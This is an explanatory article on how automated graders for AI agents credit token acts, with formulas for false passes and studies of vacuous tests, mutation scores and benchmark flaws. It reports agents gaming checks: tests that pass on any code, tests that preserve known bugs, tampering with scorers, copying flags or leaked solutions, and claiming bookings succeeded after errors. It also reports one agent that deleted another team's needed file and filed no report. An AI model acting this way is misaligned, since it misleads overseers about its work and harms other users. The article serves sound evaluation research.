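# When Automated Graders Credit a Token Gesture as the Finished Task

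## How automated graders score an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, editing files or browsing the web. Developers and researchers now run agents on far more tasks than people could check by hand, so they use automated graders for most of the scoring. An automated grader is a program or a second language model that turns an agent's work into a score.

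Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a function and add a test for the fix. The agent edits the function but doesn't fix the bug. It then writes a test that calls the function and checks only that the result has the same type as itself, which is true of any result. The grading program runs every test in the project, including the new one, finds no failures and awards full marks.

The case is invented, but *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) uses the same grading rule. It gives agents 199 programming tasks, nearly all of them new features rather than bug fixes, and passes a run if every test succeeds, including the tests the agent wrote itself. Yan and Kjolstad warn that a pass shows only that the new code agrees with the agent's own tests and breaks nothing the older tests cover.

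TensorBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that each have a starting situation and a grader. Researchers can use it to compare agents. The full record of one run is its trajectory, which includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

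*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgments. On that view, a score cannot support claims that go beyond its evidence. The paper also finds that many benchmarks collect whole trajectories but score only the final result.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to check is the agent's final text. If the task was to answer a question, that text is the work itself, and a program can compare it with a reference answer. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a program that searches for the right phrase will also accept the phrase with "not" in front of it, or an answer that lists every possibility.

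When a task requires an agent to do something, the agent's reply is only its account of the work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) compared grading the reply alone with using a full set of checks, on 555 business tasks in which agents talk to a simulated customer and change records. For the four systems examined this way, the success rate was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher when only the reply was graded.

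A log of the agent's actions shows which tools it called, with what arguments, in what order, and what came back. A grader can use it to catch an agent that announced a refund but never issued it. The log also exposes shortcuts. An agent asked to fix a bug may copy the published patch from the project's public history, and *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) notes that nobody can tell this from a real repair without the log.

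A record of the right calls does not guarantee the right result. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the agent put a $15.50 checkout through twice. The reply passed, and all the required actions appeared in the required order. But the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155, and only a check of the stored records caught the error.

That check belongs to the third kind of evidence, the state that the agent leaves behind in files, databases and settings. For many tasks, this is the closest a grader can get to checking whether the agent achieved the task's purpose. Anthropic's guide cites WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, where the grader confirms that an order exists in the shop's own records rather than relying on the confirmation page. But the final state shows little about how the agent got there, and the grader misses damage to any record that nobody thought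 to compare.

In some tasks, the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, for example, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should be unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

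Finally, a grader can run code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, accepts a patch if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. Running a program can reveal behaviour that a reader might miss, but only for the inputs tested and the properties checked. For example, the ReLU function, common in machine learning, returns zero for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers cannot distinguish it from a function that always returns zero.

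*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a subtler case in Django, a framework for building websites. An explicit flush command was supposed to send waiting text to its destination immediately, but it didn't. An agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder left that command unchanged and added a flush to the write command instead. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks that a flush reached the underlying stream. The writes now triggered flushes of their own, so the patch passed every official check even though the explicit flush command still did nothing. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of flushes after a write and then calling the explicit flush.

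### Programs, judges and rubrics

A programmatic grader applies a fixed rule in code, such as comparing strings, comparing databases, or running tests. It is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can reproduce its results. Its drawback, according to Anthropic's guide, is that it rejects good work that takes an unexpected form. It also requires someone to define success in advance as a condition that a machine can check.

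For much of the work agents do, nobody can write an adequate test. *sudo L7* (2026) presents 60 open-ended software-engineering tasks and doesn't use hidden unit tests because they would force every valid solution through a single test suite. A market survey or a literature review has no test suite.

A second obstacle is access to the decisive check. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an agent works on a live system, this check might mean issuing the refund or placing the order, which no one should do just to grade the agent.

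In these situations, developers use a judge, a grader that is itself a language model. The judge reads the final text or the trajectory, usually with a rubric, and returns a verdict. A rubric is a weighted list of requirements, called criteria. The tasks in *sudo L7* have 1,287 criteria in total, with a median of 22 per task.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a score. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which can be negative for faults. The judge returns gₖ = 1 if it finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and the score rises with the sum of wₖgₖ. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for removing a bug, 3 for a test that fails without the fix and 2 for an accurate summary. A judge that marks only the first two as met awards 8 out of 10, even if that test also passes without the fix.

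A judge can also reach the wrong verdict even when it sees the decisive evidence. In one airline run that Quinn and colleagues report, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A judge with a generic rubric read the whole exchange, including the error, and passed it with high confidence. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the example is little evidence of how often a stronger one would make this mistake.

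Many benchmarks use both types of grader. Banerjee and colleagues use programs to check actions, their order and stored records, and use a judge only to check the wording of the reply. A run succeeds if every check declared for the task passes, and the judge cannot override a program.

### What depends on the scores

Scores are used to rank models, so grading errors also distort the rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. Teams also use scores when deciding what to release. Anthropic's guide describes teams that run hundreds of test scenarios before they ship a change and use the same suites to decide whether to switch to a newer model.

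The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and a grader gives each attempt a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. The reward is the only link between this procedure and the purpose of the task, so training reinforces a habit that earns reward without doing the work just as it would a good habit.

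For mathematics and coding, the reward often comes from a rule-based program. Where no such program exists, a judge with a rubric can supply the reward, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Turning an evaluation into a reward takes little effort. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric-scoring software whose scores also served as the reward in a 50-step training run, where the judging cost about $12. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), training with a different judge produces a meaningfully different model even when the rubric stays the same.

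### False passes and false fails

A grader that returns pass or fail can err by passing unfinished work (a false pass) or failing finished work (a false fail). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a false fail in WebArena, where the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task called for. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, since a false pass can put a broken agent into service, while a false fail may only require a retry.

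The false-pass rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of truly successful runs that it fails. Let s be the true success rate. Successful runs make up a fraction s of the total, and the grader passes all of them except the false fails. Failed runs make up the remaining 1 − s, and the grader passes some of those too. Hence:

measured pass rate = s(1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s)(false-pass rate)

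False passes inflate the measured success rate most for weak agents, because weak agents produce more failures that the grader can mistake for successes. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 20% of its tasks, and the grader passes 17% of failed work and never fails good work. The measured rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.336, or about 34%. False passes make up 13.6 of those 33.6 percentage points, so about two fifths of the passes are for work that the agent did not finish. If an agent truly succeeds on 80% of its tasks, the same grader gives a measured rate of 83.4%, and only about one pass in 25 is false.

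False passes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and receives false passes on 5% of its failures, while another succeeds on 20% but presents its failures well enough to receive false passes on 30% of them. If there are no false fails, their measured success rates are 43% and 44%, so the worse agent ranks higher. Results from TensorBench give reason to expect such differences between agents. The share of judged runs containing tests that pass whatever the code does ranged from zero for three of the agents to about a quarter for another.

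Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula in the language of medical testing, where sensitivity is one minus the false-fail rate and specificity is one minus the false-pass rate. They show that the measured rate comes out too high when s lies below a threshold, the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, and too low when s lies above it. With a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, the threshold is 75%. Anyone who knows the two error rates can also run the formula backwards:

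s = (measured pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For the first agent above, this gives (0.336 − 0.17) / 0.83 = 0.20, the correct value. The error rates have to come from a sample of runs that people or a trusted check have already marked.

The 17% in the example is a real figure, but the results behind it are messier. Quinn and colleagues tried their generic judge on 62 τ-bench runs, of which 52 had failed and 10 had succeeded. The judge passed 9 of the 52 failures (17%) and failed 8 of the 10 successes. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, it passed 11 runs in total, and the measured success rate of 18% was close to the true rate of 16%.

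Correction helps little with a judge like this, because the denominator of the second formula is only about 0.03, so small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in the estimate. Using a false-pass rate of 16% instead of 17.3% would move the estimate of s from 16% to 44%. Even an accurate average would not help a training run, which rewards attempts one at a time. A run that used this judge's passes as the reward would have reinforced nine failures and two successes.

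## What it means to credit a token act

Graders pass unfinished work for many reasons. A judge can overlook an error message, and a program can compare the wrong records. A more systematic cause is that graders check for a visible sign of an act instead of the act itself, because most acts leave such a sign and it is easier to check.

That sign is the act's surface marker. A link is the surface marker of citing a source, a test file of testing, and a logged call of using a tool. The substantive act is what the task asked for, and its effect identifies it. A citation has to lead to a source that supports the claim, and a test has to be able to fail when the code is wrong. An agent that supplies the marker without the effect performs a token act. Here "token" has the same sense as in "token gesture" and doesn't refer to the units of text that language models process.

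A grader gives token credit when three conditions hold:

1. The task requires an act with a certain effect.
2. The submission shows the act's surface marker but lacks the effect.
3. The grader awards the credit for the act.

The agent discussed earlier wrote a test that compared the type of a result with itself. Its task called for a test of the fix, meaning one that fails on the unrepaired code. The agent's test would have passed on any code, but the grading program counted it anyway.

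Credit here applies to a single requirement, so one run can receive both earned and token credit. For example, an agent might earn five points for properly fixing a bug and receive three points of token credit for a worthless test.

### Why the definition needs all three conditions

The definition needs to include the required effect, separately from the grader's rule. If the rule defined the task, anything the grader accepted would count as finished work, and a false pass would be impossible. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls passing unit tests a proxy for working code and user ratings a proxy for helpful conversation. Recognizing that a proxy has failed requires a separate description of what it stands for.

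Sometimes that description is missing. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra plays chess against a strong program. Astra was told that the evaluation measured "your ability to play chess" and had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning. In five further runs, Astra did not use the engine and lost every game.

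Winning with an engine gives the appearance of chess skill without the skill, but it is a token act only if the task required unaided play. Hoang argues that the original wording left this open, especially for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. The result doesn't show that Astra honestly misread the first prompt, since the extra file may also have served as a warning. It does show that a task's description of the required act can change both what an agent submits and how a reader should classify it.

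The definition has to include the missing effect because good work shows markers too. A link to a source that supports a claim looks just like a link to one that doesn't. We can identify the grader's error by whether the marker is present. A grader that awards points for a test when the submission contains none has misread the submission, while one that awards them for a worthless test has read the submission correctly but hasn't checked whether the test is any good.

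If an agent submits a token act and the grader rejects it, the agent has still not done the work, but the score is right.

### A counterfactual test

If the score would stay the same after someone removed the substance of the act and kept the marker, then the grader has made this error, since the marker alone was enough to earn the credit.

Suppose a criterion gives 3 points for a test that fails without the fix. One grader looks only for a new test that passes. Another also runs the new test on the unfixed code and requires it to fail.

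| Submission | Marker | Effect | Grader that looks for a passing test | Grader that also runs it on the unrepaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that catches the bug | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| A test that compares a type with itself | yes | no | 3 | 0 |
| No test | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The score is S(m, e), where m is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it is absent, and e does the same for the effect. The grader's credit for substance is S(1, 1) − S(1, 0), and its credit for the marker alone is S(1, 0) − S(0, 0). The grader that looks for a passing test gives 0 points for substance and 3 for the marker. The one that also runs the test on the unrepaired code gives 3 points for substance and 0 for the marker. Many graders could fall in between. For example, a judge that gives 3 points to the real test and 2 to the worthless one is giving 1 point for substance and 2 for the marker.

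In the fourth combination, S(0, 1), the effect is present but the usual marker is missing. For example, an agent may put a good test in an unexpected folder. A grader that searches only the usual folder gives the test no credit, which is a false fail. Relying on markers can therefore cause false passes as well as false fails.

The comparison makes sense only for work that has earned credit, because a broken grader that gives everything zero also shows no change when the substance is removed. If the submission is already a token act, there is no substance to remove, so the comparison has to add the missing substance and check whether the score rises. Everything else should stay the same. A literature review without its analysis is shorter, and a judge that favours length might mark it down for that reason alone.

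Some requirements leave no room for token credit because the marker the grader checks is the effect itself, so nobody can remove the effect and leave the marker. For example, if the task is to place an order and the grader looks for the order in the shop's own database, deleting the order also deletes the evidence.

### Errors that resemble token credit

Zhu, Jin and their co-authors built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written for benchmark designers, around two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability under test. Token credit is a failure of outcome validity because the grader marks the task as complete when the agent has not completed it.

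An agent can also get a false success by tampering with the scoring program. In some tasks, the scoring code sits in a folder the agent can edit, so the agent can replace the grader with code that reports full marks. The counterfactual test alone can't distinguish this from token credit, since a rigged scorer gives full marks whether or not the agent did the substance of the task. Rescoring the submission with a clean copy of the scorer can, because only a token act would keep its marks.

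*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) groups several shortcuts in a set of tasks for agents with tools: tampering with functions that affect the evaluation, inferring answers from stray metadata, and skipping verification steps. That grouping suits a study of how agents behave, but someone repairing a grader needs to treat the shortcuts separately, because locking the scoring code doesn't stop an agent from getting credit after skipping a verification step.

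An agent that copies a leaked answer may submit correct work. A patch copied from a project's public history still fixes the program, but it gives no evidence that the agent could have written it, so this is a failure of task validity.

Hacking exercises are harder to classify. In Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises, the agent has to attack a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. NIST, the US standards agency, identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding a flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. An agent that follows a walkthrough may still carry out the attack. But a flag's only use is to show that the attack was carried out, so a flag copied from a web page meets all three conditions for token credit. Such cases are still worth counting separately, because the copied flag is correct and inspecting it more closely would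 not help. The remedy is to block the agent's access to the source.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The methods included searching the internet for published solutions and reading flag files from the evaluation's infrastructure. Much of the gap comes from models finding existing answers, so not all of it should be counted as credit for token acts.

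An agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden route, which some researchers call corrupt success. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks. The institute counts an action as cheating if the agent uses it to reach its goal and the rules ban it or put it out of scope. If the agent does reach the goal, credit for the result is not token credit. The agent has still broken a requirement about how to do the work, which a grader can penalise separately.

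Honest partial work is easier to classify because it contains nothing that looks like the missing part. The earlier rubric gives 5 points for the repair, 3 for the test and 2 for the summary, so an agent that removes the bug, writes no test and says so should get 7 out of 10. An agent that removes the bug and adds a worthless test has done the same amount of useful work, but a weak grader gives it 10 if the summary is otherwise accurate.

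Fluent but wrong work is the hardest to distinguish from a token act, because it too lacks something the task required. A test that expects a function to return 41 when the right answer is 42 is a bad test, but it is still a test because it can fail, whereas a test that compares a type with itself can't. Similarly, a market analysis that draws the wrong conclusion from real figures is still an analysis, but headings over empty generalities are not.

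The counterfactual test helps show why a judge passed a faulty analysis. It replaces the argument with padding and keeps the headings. If the score drops, the judge was responding to the argument but missed the mistake in it. If the score stays the same, the headings were enough, so this judge would credit a token act and needs to look past the headings.

We name some acts, such as repairing or booking, by their success, so a failed attempt at one doesn't count as doing it. For example, the Django patch that Gao examined passed the official test but left the explicit flush command broken. Making that command work would not have raised the score. The patch received token credit for a repair, even though it was not an empty placeholder.

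### Intent, weakness and tendency

Token credit differs from reward hacking, the more common term, because it describes what a grader does rather than what an agent does. None of its three conditions refers to what the agent wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Both definitions describe an agent's behaviour, although the intent they refer to is the designer's.

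A grader that credits a token act has made a mistake whatever the agent's motive, which is often unclear. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how ambiguous the behaviour can be. In many runs of one programming task, the agent wrongly assumed that the task came with the answers. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes. The paper takes this as a sign that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, but a written rationale is weak evidence of motive because it may be an excuse.

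An agent may openly write "I added a placeholder test" in its summary and still get the points, because the grading program never reads the summary. If the agent instead says the task is complete when the recorded state shows otherwise, that is a false success, which is a fault in the agent's report and can occur whether or not a grader accepts the claim.

How often token credit occurs depends on two quantities:

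share of runs with token credit = (share of runs with a token act) × (share of those token acts that the grader credits)

Suppose each run has one requirement, and an agent performs a token act in 2% of its runs under a grader that credits 90% of those acts. A second agent performs one in 36% of its runs, but its grader credits only 5% of them. Both agents receive token credit in 1.8% of runs, even though the first grader is much weaker and the second agent performs token acts far more often. If the first grader graded the second agent, that agent would receive token credit in 32.4% of runs.

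Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures reward hacking by agents. Its figure for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures at the high end, which are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

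The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the uncertainty is considerable. For example, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This uncertainty makes the exact order near the top doubtful, but it can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan's 62.8% measures the cheating itself, not how often an ordinary grader would have passed it. The count also includes much more than token acts. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. The agent did free the space, so a grader that credited it for doing so would not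 be crediting a token act, however bad the decision was.

An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record of teammates' submissions was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

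Instructions can also lower the cheating rate. In Kouremetis's study, stricter prompts cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on the same tasks. But they increased cheating for four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure. A low rate under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence that a weak grader is good enough.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without reducing task success. This was a relative fall of 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents stayed the same while their opportunities to exploit the environment changed, so a falling exploit rate need not mean that a model has become more honest.

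Measuring an agent's tendency to cheat also requires recognising cheating, which brings back the problem of grading. METR compared an automated monitor with a simple rule that flagged suspiciously high scores. Both caught two cases of reward hacking, the monitor alone caught two more, and the rule alone caught one. Efroni plants hacks in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more trustworthy for planted hacks, but an agent may behave differently when it finds a hack that nobody planted.

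Researchers can show that a grader has a weakness without evidence that any agent has exploited it. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, without resolving a single task. We can't infer from this that any model on the leaderboard ever did so.

### Hard cases

Some rules require only a formality. If a project requires a licence notice at the top of every file, an agent that pastes in the notice has fully complied, whether or not it understood the notice, because the rule has no further purpose. The rule "include at least one test" is more awkward, because a worthless test literally satisfies it. If the person who wrote the rule wanted to keep a bug from returning, the wording leaves that out, and the fair response is to rewrite the rule before blaming the grader for applying it.

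A small act isn't a token one if it completes the task. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" may fully repair a program that skips the last item in a list. A 400-line patch that still leaves the item out looks like hard work but doesn't fix the program. A grader that treats length as evidence of effort will misjudge both patches.

A search that confirms a known answer is harder to judge. Suppose a task tells an agent to check a date against a source. The agent already has the right date and finds a reliable page that agrees, so the answer stays the same. The agent has still checked the date if it read the page and would have corrected the date had the source disagreed. An agent that ignores whatever the search returns has only produced a logged call. The two runs can look almost identical when the source agrees, but supplying a source that disagrees separates them.

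In some tasks, such as the impossible requests among τ-bench's airline tasks, the right thing to do is nothing or nearly nothing. A good agent would look up the booking, read the rule, see that it applies and refuse. None of these steps changes the airline's database.

The empty-response agent that Zhu and colleagues tested looked up nothing, applied no rule and told the customer nothing, yet it too left the database in the correct state. Its pass rate was 38%, compared with 35% for the agent built on GPT-4o.

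Since the GPT-4o agent scored lower, it must have failed some of the tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. The benchmark usefully penalises an agent for making a change it should have refused, but it gives the same credit for no response as for a reasoned refusal. This also raises the baseline score. An agent that matched the empty agent on the tasks it passes and solved half of the rest would score 69%, although it had shown real ability on only 31% of the total.

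This is a limiting case of token credit because the agent didn't even have to produce a marker. The unchanged database was there before the run began. If a token act must be something an agent does, this run contained no token act, though the grader would have credited one. The counterfactual test still gives a clear answer, because removing the lookup, the reading of the rule and the refusal doesn't change the score. The case also shows that token credit doesn't require intent, since an agent that always returns an empty response has no plan to deceive anyone.

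How to classify the fault is debatable. Zhu and colleagues' paper treats it as a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing any ticketing rules. Yet their website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Both classifications are defensible, depending on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the empty agent completes it without the relevant ability, which is a failure of task validity. If the task is to handle the customer's request, the empty agent fails and the grader wrongly passes it, which is a failure of outcome validity.

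A patch for the benchmark has since come out. Any fix has to require something an agent can't do by staying silent, such as making a call that looks up the ticket and sending a reply that refuses the change. But these are surface markers too. An agent that looked up the ticket, ignored the result and refused every request would still be right on the impossible tasks.

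## Tests that pass whatever the code does

In programming tasks, the easiest surface marker to supply is a passing test. A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the code should give. Programmers rerun their tests after every change to check whether the change broke anything.

A pass is informative only if the test would have failed on broken code. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of being correct, and a test always passes when it is. If the test also passes on one broken version in five, a pass raises the chance that the function is correct to 83%. If the test passes on every broken version, as it does when it compares the type of a result with itself, the chance stays at 50%.

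To find out how a test behaves on broken code, someone has to break the code and run the test again. A grader can avoid this effort by counting the tests, checking that they pass, or measuring how much of the program they run, but a test that checks nothing does well on all three measures.

The usual measure of how much of a program the tests run is line coverage:

line coverage = lines that the passing tests run / all measurable lines

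Low coverage is a useful warning, because no test can have checked a line that never ran. But a line can also run without any test checking its result, so high coverage is much weaker evidence. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, cites a parser (a program that turns text into structured data) whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any of the parsed results. Hill also cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who generated 31,000 test suites for five systems. After controlling for suite size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to catch artificial faults.

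Two other measures involve breaking the code on purpose. The vacuous-test rate is the share of passing tests that still pass after a program replaces the body of every function with a stub that only returns an empty or default value.

Mutation testing makes many small edits to the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus. Each edited copy is a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails, hangs or crashes on it, and a mutant is viable if it compiles:

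mutation score = killed mutants / viable mutants

Some edits don't change what the program does, so no test could kill them, and even an excellent suite may score below 100%.

### One function and three tests

For example, a function might compute a discounted price as price − price × percent / 100. Three tests call it with a price of 200 and a discount of 10%. Test (a) has no assertions, test (b) asserts that the result is not None (Python's value for "nothing"), and test (c) asserts that the result is 180.

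| Test | Line coverage | On a stub that returns None | With plus in place of minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) asserts nothing | 100% | passes | passes |
| (b) asserts that the result is not None | 100% | fails | passes |
| (c) asserts that the result is 180 | 100% | fails | fails |

All three tests have full coverage because the function has only one line. The stub exposes (a) but not (b). Test (a) still passes even though the function no longer does anything. Swapping minus for plus exposes (b), which still passes because the function returns 220 rather than None. Test (c) fails both times, as it should.

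The easiest way to pass is different for each check. A test satisfies the coverage check if it calls the function, and the stub check if it asserts that the function returned something. To satisfy mutation testing, an agent can run the function and copy its output into the test as the expected value, without checking that the output is correct.

Suppose the programmer had originally typed plus by mistake. The function would return 220, and a test that checks for 220 would pass. The test would also kill the mutant that swaps plus for minus and the one that changes 100 to 101. The mutation score would look excellent, but the test would help keep the bug in place, because it would fail if anyone fixed the function. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the code, and it treats the existing code as correct.

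Test (c) also tries only one input, so a function that ignores the percentage and always subtracts 20 would pass it.

### What agents write when asked for a test suite

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, applied these measures to 240 open-source projects, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust, with up to 10,000 lines of code per project. They deleted the human-written tests and asked three coding agents to write new ones. They also renamed variables and removed comments so that the agents could rely less on memory. The agents could run their tests but not access the internet. The researchers instructed them to write only assertions that would fail if the code's behaviour changed, and forbade tests that assert nothing.

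| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous tests, all projects | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 81.8% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 62.5% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 10.1% | 13.2% |

All three agents' test suites scored higher than the human-written ones on both mutation score and line coverage. Roughly one test in ten was vacuous, meaning it passed on a stub, with no clear difference between the agents as a group and people.

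Claude Code had both the highest mutation score and the highest vacuous-test rate. This is possible because one good test is enough to kill a mutant, so adding empty tests raises the vacuous-test rate without lowering the mutation score or the coverage. Claude Code relied heavily on volume, covering 2.2 lines of code per test, compared with 8.5 for the human developers and 11.6 for Codex. A grader that counts tests would reward this volume whether or not the extra tests contributed anything.

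The vacuous-test rate is an approximate measure of worthless tests. It can include reasonable tests because, in C++ and Rust, the stub may return a default value such as zero, which is sometimes the right answer. For example, a test that a 100% discount brings the price to zero is reasonable, but it would pass on a stub that returns zero. The rate also misses tests like (b) that check almost nothing. The similar human figure is another reason not to read 13.5% as the share of tests that an agent faked.

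The agents' lead over people shrank on bigger projects. Codex's mutation score fell from 83.7% on the smallest projects to 54.6% on those with more than 5,000 lines, slightly below the human score of 56.6%. Claude Code still led on these larger projects, with 75.2%.

Pasternak and colleagues also had a judge list the important behaviours of each project and counted how many each test suite covered. The agents' suites covered between 82.5% and 89.6%, and the human suites 59.9%. But a behaviour counted as covered if a simple text pattern for it appeared in the tests, so a test that named the behaviour and asserted nothing could have earned credit. This part of the agents' lead therefore deserves less weight than the mutation scores.

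The trajectories show how some of the weak tests arose. The researchers examined 675 runs by Codex, three on each of 225 projects. In 75 runs (11.1%), the final suite contained what they call an oracle-formation failure. An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a result is right. The category includes assertions that the agent weakened until they no longer checked the intended property, but also assertions that preserve a known bug.

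In one run, Codex noticed that a geometry library computed the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test requiring that a circle of radius 2 have an area of 8π, twice the true value. All 104 tests in the suite passed. The task required the suite to pass and did not allow Codex to edit the library, but Codex could have left that assertion out. The test would satisfy all three measures, because it runs the code, fails on a stub, and kills any mutant that changes the incorrect formula.

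In another run, on a library for river data, Codex first wrote a test that expected a specific error message when the caller left out required inputs. The library contained a check meant to produce that message, but the program crashed later with an unrelated arithmetic error. Codex changed the test to expect the arithmetic error, so the test now accepts the possible bug it had found.

In 376 runs (55.7%), Codex made no recorded attempt to measure coverage. It ran the tests and repaired them until they passed, but a passing result doesn't show which code the tests missed. A passing suite was the only feedback the agent used in these runs, though this doesn't prove that the suites were poor.

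The researchers then tried a stricter prompt on 41 projects, telling Codex to list all the source files, derive expected results independently of the code's output, and measure coverage before stopping. Coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%, but the vacuous-test rate fell only from 3.9% to 3.6%. These figures compare one run of the new prompt with the average of three runs of the old one, so small differences may be noise.

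Averages can also hide a loss when agents translate tests instead of writing them. On 50 projects that the researchers had converted from C++ to Rust, the translated suites had average mutation scores of 48.9% to 51.4%, not far below the originals' 55.9%. Yet in 55% of the projects the translated suite killed fewer mutants than its source, and in the worst case it lost nearly 70% of the original score. A complete set of translated test files is therefore poor evidence that the new tests check as much as the originals did.

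### Benchmarks that grade the tests themselves

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 tasks in which an agent has to write missing tests for a real project. The agent submits its tests with a list of everything it added, and the benchmark grades them in three steps. First, a judge checks that the list is accurate. A program then runs the listed tests twice. They must all pass on the working code and all fail after the program disables the code they test. Finally, a judge compares the tests with an expert's rubric. The tests must meet every mandatory criterion, each of which names a case they have to cover.

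The second step is called a mutation check, but it is closer to the stub check above because it disables the whole behaviour instead of changing one small detail. Its strictness comes from requiring every listed test to fail, so a single worthless test fails the task and an agent gains nothing by padding its suite. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page reports that models that write many tests tend to fail this step more often.

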